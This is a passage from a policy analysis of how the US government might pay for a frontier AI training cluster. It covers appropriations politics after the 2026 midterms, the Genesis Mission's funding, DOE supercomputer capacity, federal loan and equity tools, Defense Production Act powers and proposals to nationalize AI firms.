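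Appropriators work with amounts much smaller than $100 billion, which is more than 5 percent of all discretionary outlays and 11 percent of defense discretionary outlays. That sum is nearly eight times the domestic cuts that Democrats attacked and almost 17 times the $6 billion that the Pentagon can transfer between accounts, a limit that the House bill would cut to $3 billion. House appropriators took $9.2 billion from the president's request for procurement and added $2.2 billion to his request for research, the largest changes any of the defense committees had proposed by August.

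The House committee approved a $234 billion increase, more than twice the cost of this AI project, on a party-line vote of 34 to 27. But the president had asked for that increase, and it still needed 60 votes in the Senate. If Democrats insisted on an equal increase for domestic programs, a $100 billion AI project in the defense budget would add $200 billion a year to spending, and all the interest figures above would double.

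The deficit therefore limits an AI project mainly by making it harder to win votes in Congress. Members would have to vote for the project, which they did not have to do for the lost tariff revenue, and some would refuse on principle. Offering savings elsewhere in the budget might win them over, but the attempt to find savings for defense in 2026 brought Medicaid into the debate and scared off other members.

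### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Both Republicans who lead the Senate's work on defense appropriations will be gone when the new Congress meets in January, because Collins lost her seat in Maine (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026) and McConnell is retiring.

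Republicans can still use reconciliation until then, but in mid-November Santaliz counted only 16 House session days left. The 2025 law took 18 weeks from the first House vote and the immigration law about two months. No rule prevents Congress from passing a bill faster, but Republicans would first have to agree on one.

From January, Democrats will decide whether there is a budget resolution and what it contains. They could pass a reconciliation bill without Republican votes, but Trump could veto it, and they will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Until January 2029, reconciliation could therefore fund an AI project only if the president and the Democratic leaders both wanted it. It could then help them get past Republican senators who tried to block the deal, though a president of their own party could probably persuade at least six of those senators to join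 54 Democrats and pass an ordinary bill.

An administration that wants a cluster will have to bargain for it through regular appropriations. Murray is in line to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defense subcommittee, has said she refuses to give the Pentagon "a blank check". In return for funding, they may ask for domestic spending, limits on the Iran war or a civilian agency in charge of the cluster. Stopgap bills don't normally fund new projects, and the first regular bills the new majority could write from the start are those for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

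## The Genesis Mission: the federal AI effort that exists

The federal government already has a national AI program, the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. When President Trump launched it in November 2025, the White House compared its scope to that of the Manhattan Project. For fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators have proposed about $468 million for the department's work on it, less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

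### What the executive order set up

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363. Babin (2025) told the House Science Committee in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* that the program would join the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. They are to build a shared platform that links supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies to scientific instruments.

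The platform will gather federal scientific data and train AI models on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race*. The order called for at least 20 technical challenges in fields such as materials, biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and a yearly review of the list. Officials have since added the broader aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

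The US-China commission proposed a program to acquire artificial general intelligence, while the Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to particular scientific problems. A model that predicts how a material behaves can be useful at a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and researchers can often adapt an existing model instead of training one. The department now calls its aim "Super Intelligence" for science, but it has spread its grants over hundreds of projects.

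The order came with no money because a president cannot appropriate any. Kovac (2026) notes in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the program had no defined budget at launch.

### Where the money has come from

| Date | Source | Millions of dollars | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|
| July 2025 | Reconciliation law, for AI models for science | 150 | Expired September 30, 2026 |
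| July 2025 | Reconciliation law, for the nuclear weapons agency | 115 | Law |
| April 2026 | Request for an AI and quantum office | 1,200 | Rejected by appropriators in both chambers |
| July 2026 | Commitments by about 15 agencies | over 5,000 | Drawn from agency budgets |
| October 2026 | Pledges by 11 companies | 2,400 | Tools and computing credits |
| November 2026 | Senate draft for three department offices | 467.8 | Not yet law |

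The Genesis Mission's first $150 million came from the same law that gave the Pentagon $157 billion, and would be enough to rent a one-gigawatt cluster for less than a week. U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) required the secretary of energy to have the laboratories work with industry to clean and organize the department's data, and to begin "seed efforts" on self-improving AI models for science and engineering. The department had until September 30, 2026, to commit the money.

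*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), traces most of the program's early funding to the department's regular appropriations, including those for work the Office of Science was already funding, and to money that laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing.

On July 22, 2026, the White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion from across the government, the largest figure for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The announcement covers research awards, future funding competitions, data sets and research facilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall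 in 2027.

Very little of the $5 billion can have been new money. Congress had passed no special appropriation for it, so the agencies had to use budgets they already had or expected to get. The White House has not said publicly how much the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway. The agencies also can't easily pool the money for one large purchase, such as a cluster, because each agency's share is tied to that agency's purposes.

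The awards so far are far smaller than the headline figure. The department's main competition for research teams offered $293 million, about 60 percent of the cost of Grok 4's training run. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. In October the department announced another $159 million for larger, second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 12 of these projects, so they average about $13 million each. It also reports 297 funded projects in the first year.

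### Why appropriators refused the $1.2 billion

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. The House Appropriations Committee had rejected the request by May 22, when it reported its energy and water bill, *H.R. 9022* (2026). The Senate's November draft did not fund the request either.

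House appropriators' bill took money from renewable energy and put more into AI and computing (Picon 2026, *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*). The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists the Genesis Mission among the efforts that would get more support, but that support would go through existing offices. For example, the Department of Energy's main program for scientific computing would get $1.18 billion, an increase of $59 million.

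According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the administration wanted to transfer the $1.2 billion from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law. The same plan would have moved $3.5 billion to power plants and canceled another $15.2 billion of that law's funding for the department. House appropriators left both transfers out of their bill and did not count them as part of the president's request. Agreeing would have let the administration redirect money that an earlier Congress had approved for other purposes, including projects that members had promised to their states.

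The request also cut the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and computing, by $1.1 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as reallocated from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service describes the funding source more precisely, but the effect on researchers would have been much the same. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The House bill reversed most of that cut and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.5 billion. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program, according to Zhang.

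The $1.2 billion request equals two days of Amazon's capital spending, but appropriators would have had trouble finding that much elsewhere in the House energy and water bill. The whole bill grew by only $768 million, while the nuclear weapons agency's budget grew by $1.7 billion, so other programs already had to shrink.

Committee members expressed support for the Genesis Mission but also asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU 2026). This request for detail is the closest thing to a stated reason for the refusal. A funding request for a frontier cluster would face the same questions and would be about 30 times as large.

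The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft bill on November 12. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* that it would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. That maximum is 39 percent of what the administration wanted for the new office. At $38 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for about 12 megawatts of data center capacity. Until Congress finishes the bill, the department is operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under the current stopgap.

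Gil told Wilkinson that a shortage of money keeps the program from having as much impact as it should. He said he had spent many months making the case to both parties, with demonstrations and technical help for the committees, and that the program could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". The Genesis Mission has not won $1.2 billion in its first full budget cycle, despite having the president's backing, an existing department to run it and supportive statements from appropriators.

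### Companies contribute to the government

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies would give the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in computing credits, AI tools and other support. During the Manhattan Project and Apollo, by contrast, the government paid companies to build what it needed. The itemized pledges below come from Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) and IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026).

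| Company | Pledge, millions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Nvidia | 1,000 |
| AMD | 500 |
| OpenAI | 200 |
| Anthropic | 150 |
| Google | 150 |
| Six others, including Amazon Web Services and Micron | about 400 |
| Total | 2,400 |

The companies' total is about five times the Senate's proposed ceiling. By late November officials put industry support at $2.5 billion, perhaps because they also counted $60 million that Microsoft had promised in July. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls Microsoft's pledge "a mere drop in the bucket". It consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other help with using them.

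Such pledges probably cost the companies less than their face value. A company can price credits at what customers pay, which is well above the cost of serving one more user, and some credits may go unused. The companies also benefit because scientists learn to use their products, and the companies learn which scientific problems their models handle badly. Nvidia and AMD, which account for more than 60 percent of the total, sell chips to the same laboratories.

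The $2.4 billion in pledges could not pay for a 100-day training run on a one-gigawatt cluster, even though renting the cluster for that long would cost $2.3 billion before the owner's profit. The pledges come from 11 companies in several forms, for researchers working with more than 15 agencies, and a credit with one company cannot buy time on another's machines. Cloud capacity is also scarce, and it is unclear how the companies will reserve any for scientists, as 凤凰网's Chinese news report *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) points out.

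An agency generally cannot add outside money to its appropriation unless a law lets it accept gifts, because it could otherwise spend more on a program than Congress had decided. The Department of Energy has such a law, so it could accept a frontier model or time on a cluster from a company without a vote in Congress. The company would decide how much to give and when to stop.

### The department's new computers

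Companies are also helping to pay for the department's newest machines. In October 2025, a month before the executive order, the department and AMD announced two computers for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Lux would use AMD chips that were already on sale, and a larger machine called Discovery would follow around 2028. AMD said the pair would cost about $1 billion in public and private money. A department official told Reuters that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing power.

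A day later the department announced a similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. One machine, Equinox, would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and open in the first half of 2026, and the other, Solstice, would have 100,000. The nuclear weapons agency also plans two computers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's next generation of chips (NNSA, 2026).

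Lux was running by November 20, 2026. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox had missed its planned date. Lux also seems to have opened late, since AMD had expected to deploy it early in the year.

The older way of buying a federal supercomputer took much longer. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, was the first American exascale machine, able to perform at least a billion billion high-precision operations per second. The department opened a competition in April 2018 and announced a contract with the computer maker Cray in May 2019.

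| | Frontier | Lux |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2019 | October 2025 |
| Running | May 2022, first exascale result | By November 2026 |
| Open to all its intended users | April 2023 | |
| Time from announcement to running | 36 months | About 13 months |
| Cost | More than $600 million | Part of about $1 billion, shared with Discovery |
| Who paid | The federal government | The government and companies |
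| Main chips | 37,632 AMD MI250X | AMD MI355X; no number in the 2025 announcement |

Lux took a little over a third as long as Frontier, but this comparison overstates how much faster the new method is. Frontier's chips did not exist when the department signed the contract, and part of the price paid for developing them. Oak Ridge could install Lux's chips as soon as AMD delivered them. Private companies are still faster. xAI built the much larger Colossus 1 in 122 days.

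Even the older method avoided some of the trouble that stopped JEDI. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge for the department, buys the laboratory's computers under subcontracts, and GAO does not ordinarily hear protests over subcontracts. The laboratories also have buildings, power connections and staff who know how to run large machines. An administration that wanted a government-owned training cluster could use this route instead of a Pentagon contract, but it would still need an appropriation for its share of the cost.

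Under the partnerships, companies supply much of the capital in exchange for part of the machine, so the government needs less money at the start. But a frontier training run needs nearly every chip for months, so the department would have to persuade or pay its partner to give up its share for that time.

### How large a model could the government train?

The House Science Committee's briefing for its June 2026 budget hearing cites a November 2025 ranking in which the department ran the world's three fastest supercomputers. The ranking measures speed at high-precision arithmetic, which suits physics simulations, and it leaves out most private AI clusters because their owners don't submit results. AI training uses lower precision, so the ranking is a poor guide to which machines could train the largest models.

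First on the list was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a machine for simulating nuclear weapons. It has 44,544 AMD chips, each capable of about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. The estimate below applies Berg and Ho's assumptions for a 100-day run to these chips:

44,544 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

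Berg and Ho's imagined national project would carry out a run more than 600 times as large. Comparisons with private companies are easier in H100-hours. Each of El Capitan's chips is about as fast as one H100 in the 16-bit format, so the machine is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, that gives 106 million H100-hours. For Solstice, each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s in the table.

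| | H100 equivalents | Millions of H100-hours | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| El Capitan for 100 days | 44,000 | 106 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4's training run (2025) | | 246 | 1 |
| Solstice for 100 days, if completed as announced | 250,000 | 600 | 2.4 |
| Colossus 2 for 100 days, at its June 2026 size | 1,100,000 | 2,640 | 10.7 |

So El Capitan could do a bit less than half of Grok 4's training in 100 days, if its software used the chips as efficiently as xAI's did. Lux may not do much better. Oak Ridge's director said in 2025 that Lux would have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. If he was comparing it with Frontier, Lux is about as powerful for AI training as El Capitan.

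The gap with today's frontier is wider, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If training costs have kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a top run at the end of 2026 costs about six times as much as Grok 4 did. That would buy about 1.5 billion H100-hours even if computing has not become cheaper, and El Capitan would need almost four years to supply them.

Solstice could manage that run in about eight months if the department had the whole machine. A run on El Capitan would need no new hardware, so the department could start without waiting for Congress to fund a cluster. But it would displace the weapons simulations Congress paid for, and after 100 days the government would have a model smaller than one a private company released in 2025.

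## Loans, equity stakes and compulsory powers in place of appropriations

In 2026 appropriators in both chambers refused to give the Genesis Mission $1.2 billion. Under the July 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy can lend or guarantee up to $450 billion. Congress appropriated only about $2.5 billion in that law to cover the expected losses. The government has also taken shares in companies, and it can order companies to serve it before their other customers. These powers could help an AI project obtain financing, chips or computing time, but they would not give an agency $38 billion to spend on its own cluster.

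### How $500 million can support $100 billion of loans

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency that makes a loan does not need budget authority for the whole amount. It needs only enough for the credit subsidy, the expected cost of the loan to the government over its lifetime:

credit subsidy = amount lent − present value of expected repayments

Present value is what future payments are worth today when discounted at the Treasury's borrowing rate. The repayments include interest, fees and whatever the government recovers after a default. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the program.

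The reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans for critical minerals and related industries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026). To lend the full amount, officials would have to expect repayments worth $99.5 billion:

$100 billion − $99.5 billion = $0.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of the amount lent

The loans would add about $100 billion to the federal debt at first, but only $0.5 billion to the deficit, because the companies' repayments are supposed to cover the other $99.5 billion that the Treasury borrows.

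An expected loss of 0.5 percent is very low. If companies paid the same interest rate the Treasury pays to borrow, and the government recovered half the money in each default, the subsidy would cover defaults on only 1 percent of the lending. Higher interest rates would cover more defaults, and the Pentagon expects to make money on some loans. OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account*, a copy of a White House budget office record, shows $38.7 million going to an account for such expected gains.

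Congress set the $100 billion as a ceiling. If officials expect larger losses, the $500 million will run out long before they reach that ceiling. The table shows the loss rates implied by different laws and estimates.

| Program | Subsidy, millions of dollars | Lending supported, billions of dollars | Implied loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pentagon, critical minerals (2025 law) | 500 | up to 100 | 0.5% |
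| Pentagon, other technologies (2025 law) | 1,000 | up to 100 | 1.0% |
| Pentagon, regular fiscal 2026 appropriation | 97.8 | up to 4.4 | 2.2% |
| Energy Department, higher estimate | 1,000 | up to 200 | 0.5% |
| Energy Department, lower estimate | 1,000 | about 15 | 6.7% |

The two Energy Department estimates concern the same $1 billion. The lawyers McDonald and Steinbauer (2025) give the higher one in *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Reshapes DOE Loan Programs*. Mondaq's *Update on the One Big Beautiful Bill* gives the lower one, which uses the department's typical subsidy rates and is probably the better guide to ordinary lending.

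Suppose Congress allowed a federal loan of $30.4 billion, or 80 percent of a $38 billion cluster. The subsidy would be $152 million at a loss rate of 0.5 percent and about $2 billion at 6.7 percent. The higher rate seems more realistic, because AI chips go out of date quickly and would be poor collateral. But the executive branch estimates the loss rate, and an administration that badly wanted the cluster would be tempted to estimate low. If the loan then did worse than expected, a standing law would cover the extra cost without a new vote in Congress.

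A borrower must also repay the loan. A company with paying customers could do that, but a government laboratory funded by appropriations would later have to ask Congress for the principal and interest.

### The Pentagon's lending office

The Pentagon created its Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to finance technologies that matter to national security. The 2025 law raised its lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion, as ProPublica reports. Lending has reached only a small part of that limit, and the available counts disagree:

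- Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth claimed "over $4.5 billion in capital commitments" across six mineral deals in January 2026, in remarks cited in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Letter to DOD re Vulcan Elements Loan* (2026).
- Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) counted $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing by late May.
- The record copied by OpenOMB lists eight direct loans totaling $4.1 billion.

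The White House budget office has cleared the Pentagon to make the eight loans, but some may never go ahead. Two, for $620 million and $80 million, match the sums that the Pentagon promised to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements and its partner ReElement in November 2025. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon may not lend to ReElement because of doubts about the company's revenue projections and technology.

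Officials obligated only $20.5 million of the $500 million in subsidy money in fiscal 2025. The White House budget office had planned to release much of the remaining subsidy between fiscal 2027 and 2029. It then made all $1.48 billion available in fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Defense Industrial Base Investment Credit Program*. In October 2026 the lending office announced a conditional $1.5 billion loan to the chipmaker Wolfspeed, according to Newsroom America.

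The Pentagon is now considering a much larger loan, of $15 billion, to Hadrian Automation, a startup that plans a dozen highly automated factories for defense parts (Faturechi and Davis, 2026, *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*). The loan would be almost twice the company's estimated value and would equal the cost of 0.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. At a loss rate of 1 percent, the subsidy would be $150 million, and Congress has already provided the money.

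The office could not easily make a similar loan for a training cluster. Its governing statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital*, lists 34 eligible technologies, and neither AI nor data centers are among them. The list does include nuclear energy, several stages of chipmaking, "edge computing" and "decision science". A chip factory would clearly qualify, but a cluster would qualify only under a broad reading of one of these categories.

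The statute also requires at least 80 percent of the capital for a technology to come from nonfederal sources when the Pentagon makes a direct loan. For a $38 billion cluster, the loan could be no more than $7.6 billion. The rule covers direct loans, so a guarantee of a private bank's loan could perhaps be larger.

Officials seem to read the rule loosely. Vulcan would have needed about $2.5 billion of nonfederal capital to match a $620 million loan, more than the company's estimated value after the deal. Such decisions are also hard to challenge, because a December 2025 amendment requires courts to treat a loan agreement as "conclusively presumed" to comply with the statute once the office signs it. The Pentagon has up to 30 days after making a loan to tell the defense committees. An administration might therefore get away with calling a cluster "edge computing", at least until Congress responded.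 The office's power to make new loans ends on October 1, 2028.

Companies usually go through many months of vetting, but an official told ProPublica that the office's staff completed the Vulcan loan in weeks after a request from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm had invested in Vulcan about three months before the loan was announced, and has also invested in Hadrian. The Pentagon denies that political connections affect its decisions, and Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he did not discuss Vulcan with Navarro. But Democrats have demanded an accounting, and from January 2027 they will control the committees that can investigate. A large loan to one AI company would draw similar scrutiny, especially if the company had ties to the president.

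### The Energy Department's lending office

The Department of Energy has made larger loans. It may guarantee up to $250 billion through September 30, 2028, under a program it now calls Energy Dominance Financing. It had lent $30 billion to utilities by July 2026, according to its *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). Most of that was a $26.5 billion package for Southern Company, which is building or upgrading more than 16 gigawatts of generation in Georgia and Alabama. The department has also conditionally promised $17.5 billion for parts and materials for ten large nuclear reactors.

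These sums are big enough for a cluster, but the program finances "energy infrastructure". The department's rule in the Federal Register (2025) defines this as facilities used to produce, process, move or generate what is "needed for energy and critical minerals". A data center consumes electricity, so it does not fit the definition. The program also covers projects that "repurpose" closed energy sites, and a company might argue that a cluster at an old coal plant does so. But the department's May 2026 guidance favors projects with a "robust and direct connection" to the supply of electricity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOE Issues Updated Guidance for Energy Dominance Financing Program*.

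The Department of Energy can finance the power supply around a cluster. The Washington Examiner's *Energy Department finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* reports that the department lent $3.26 billion for transmission lines in Texas that will help serve data centers. The government can also contribute land. The department's *Powering America's AI Future* describes a partnership with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and a utility to build 10 gigawatts of generation at the department's Portsmouth Site in Ohio. Such help could matter a great deal where power is the main cause of delay, but someone else would still have to buy the chips.

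According to Greenberg Traurig, the department can finance up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs, although 40 to 60 percent is more common. The firm says a project generally cannot combine its loan with grants or loans from other federal agencies, though tax credits are allowed. A developer therefore could not simply add a Pentagon loan for the same project.

### How Intel's grants became shares

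In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, without asking Congress for new money. It used $5.7 billion in factory grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion that Intel was due to receive for making secure military chips. The Commerce Department would get about 433 million newly issued shares at $20.47 each. Intel's stock closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the shares were worth almost $2 billion more than the government was paying. Existing shareholders bore that cost, because each of their shares was a smaller part of the company.

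The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

The administration's legal case rests on broad wording in the chip program's law, which lets the commerce secretary sign contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. The law does not mention buying shares. Critics point out that Congress usually grants that power explicitly, as it did in 2018 for the federal agency that finances projects abroad. The shareholder suit over the Intel deal may help settle whether the law allows share purchases, but a ruling on the conduct of Intel's board could leave that question open.

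Some Republicans, including Senator Rand Paul, saw the government's stake in Intel as a step toward socialism. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad. The Congressional Research Service lists more general risks of such stakes: political influence over a company's decisions, favoritism toward the company, and losses for taxpayers. It also notes possible advantages, such as attracting private investors and giving the public a share of any profits.

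The Intel method would not transfer easily to an AI developer. Congress had already voted billions of dollars for Intel, whereas the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each of the four AI companies when it signed agreements with them in 2025. If the companies gave the government shares for nothing, they would receive no money for training. Any dividends would normally go to the Treasury, and an agency could not spend them on a cluster without an appropriation. If the government paid cash for new shares, the company could use the money for a training run, but the agency would need budget authority for the full price, unlike with a loan. Congress had considered letting the Pentagon's lending office buy shares but had not decided by May 2026.

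The administration has asked for $20 billion for that office's program in fiscal 2027. At the loss rate implied by the office's fiscal 2026 appropriation, this would support about $900 billion in loans, far more than the office could plausibly make. Officials may therefore want to make much riskier loans, or to have money ready to buy shares if Congress allows it.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

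The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president three main kinds of power over industry:

- **Priority ratings.** The government can require a company to accept and fill its orders before those of other customers. A DX rating, which the US-China commission wanted for AI supplies, ranks above all others.
- **Allocation.** The president can control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed if national defense requires it.
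- **Production aid.** Agencies can buy goods, promise future purchases, make loans and pay for equipment to expand domestic production.

A priority rating under the Defense Production Act puts the government's order ahead of others, but the government still has to pay for it. Under the regulations, a supplier can generally refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its usual price and terms, so a $38 billion cluster would cost the government about $38 billion with or without a rating. The rating would help the government get chips and power equipment sooner, since companies have booked them years ahead. The companies whose orders were pushed back would bear much of the cost of the delay. The act does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so officials would have to get the most advanced chips from American buyers or sellers.

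Aid to producers under the Defense Production Act needs appropriations. Congress provided $1 billion for it in the CARES Act and $10 billion more for medical supplies in 2021. In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company.

The act would be most useful for renting computing capacity. In principle, the Pentagon could use its transfer authority to pay for 100 days on a one-gigawatt cluster, and issue a rated order giving the government priority over other users. The transfer would have to meet the authority's conditions, and the cluster's owner would probably sue. Even so, this may be the shortest route to a government training run without a new appropriation.

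Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might even use the act to control the supply of computing so completely that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. She writes that a literal reading of the act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

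Most of these powers are temporary. In 2018 Congress renewed them through September 2025, and it seems to have relied on short extensions since that deadline, so a project lasting several years could not safely depend on them.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's description of the threat as "a sort of soft nationalization". Instead of carrying it out, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep a company's products out of military work.

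So nobody knows how a court would have ruled. The government would have had a fairly good case for ordering a product that Anthropic already sold. An order to retrain a model or accept new terms of use would have been much harder to defend, because Anthropic could have argued that it did not offer such a product. The companies' researchers would also have to cooperate. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 at Google signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same uses.

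### The price of taking over a company

The Defense Production Act does not let the president seize an AI company. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalize an AI developer would almost certainly need a new law.

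The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which courts usually set at fair market value. Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations when the two companies filed to go public in June 2026. One trillion dollars would buy 26 one-gigawatt clusters and is more than half of annual federal discretionary spending. A court would use the value at the time of the seizure, which could be well above or below that figure.

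Congress could authorize a seizure without voting on a price. The owners could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government would pay any award from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no overall dollar limit. This would avoid a trillion-dollar appropriation, but the Treasury would still have to borrow the money, and members of Congress would know the approximate cost when they voted.

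After buying an AI company, the government would have to pay for the computing that keeps it at the frontier. Researchers could also leave for a competitor, since the government cannot force them to stay.

### From a "backstop" to public ownership

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make AI chips cheaper to finance. Many people objected because they understood her to be asking taxpayers to insure one of the world's most valuable startups. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. Friar withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

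A guarantee of this kind would have worked like the loans described above, with a small subsidy supporting a large debt. It drew criticism despite its low budget cost. In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and that proposal drew much less anger.

By the following summer, the debate had moved to what the public should get from AI companies. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms. The companies would pay in shares, and a public fund would hold them, pay dividends to Americans, and have votes and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sanders wanted the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm people.

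Because Sanders calls the transfer a tax, the government would pay no compensation. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half their stock amounts to a seizure. The fund would give the government influence over what companies train but would raise no money for training. Investors who feared a second tax might also be less willing to finance new clusters.

Three days after Sanders's announcement, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he told reporters "would be a beautiful thing." He thought people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. His idea was milder than Sanders's. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) describes preliminary talks about companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns going to households or other public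 purposes. Altman had first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025.

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, attacked both ideas. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses and joked that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax". But he warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and might give officials a tool for surveillance and censorship. His objection would apply even more strongly to a model the government trained and owned. It also comes from the political side that would otherwise be most likely to favor a race with China.

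The stakes might also earn little for years. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026, and reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was doing better, with revenue approaching $47 billion a year in May, and was close to its first profitable quarter. By then the administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's estimate, so a stake in an AI developer would no longer be very unusual.

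Polls at the time showed growing unease about AI among Trump's voters, according to Lichtenberg. A voter who distrusts AI companies may want the government to own part of them but still object to giving them public money. Trump and Sanders both offered the public a share of the profits, which is easier to defend to such a voter than Friar's guarantee.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing AI companies only if investors abandon them. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors only a few months behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed for these reasons, the government could turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities.

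Taking over a company after it fails would solve much of the compensation problem, because the company would be cheap, but it would not reduce the cost of computing. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing would cost about $40 billion a year, a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for all federal research and development. They would accept smaller training runs, which makes their plan more affordable but less suited to staying at the frontier. They would also bring salaries into line with the civil service, and many researchers would probably leave for any private laboratory that survived. Congress would be considering the plan after a market crash, when tax revenue was likely to be falling.

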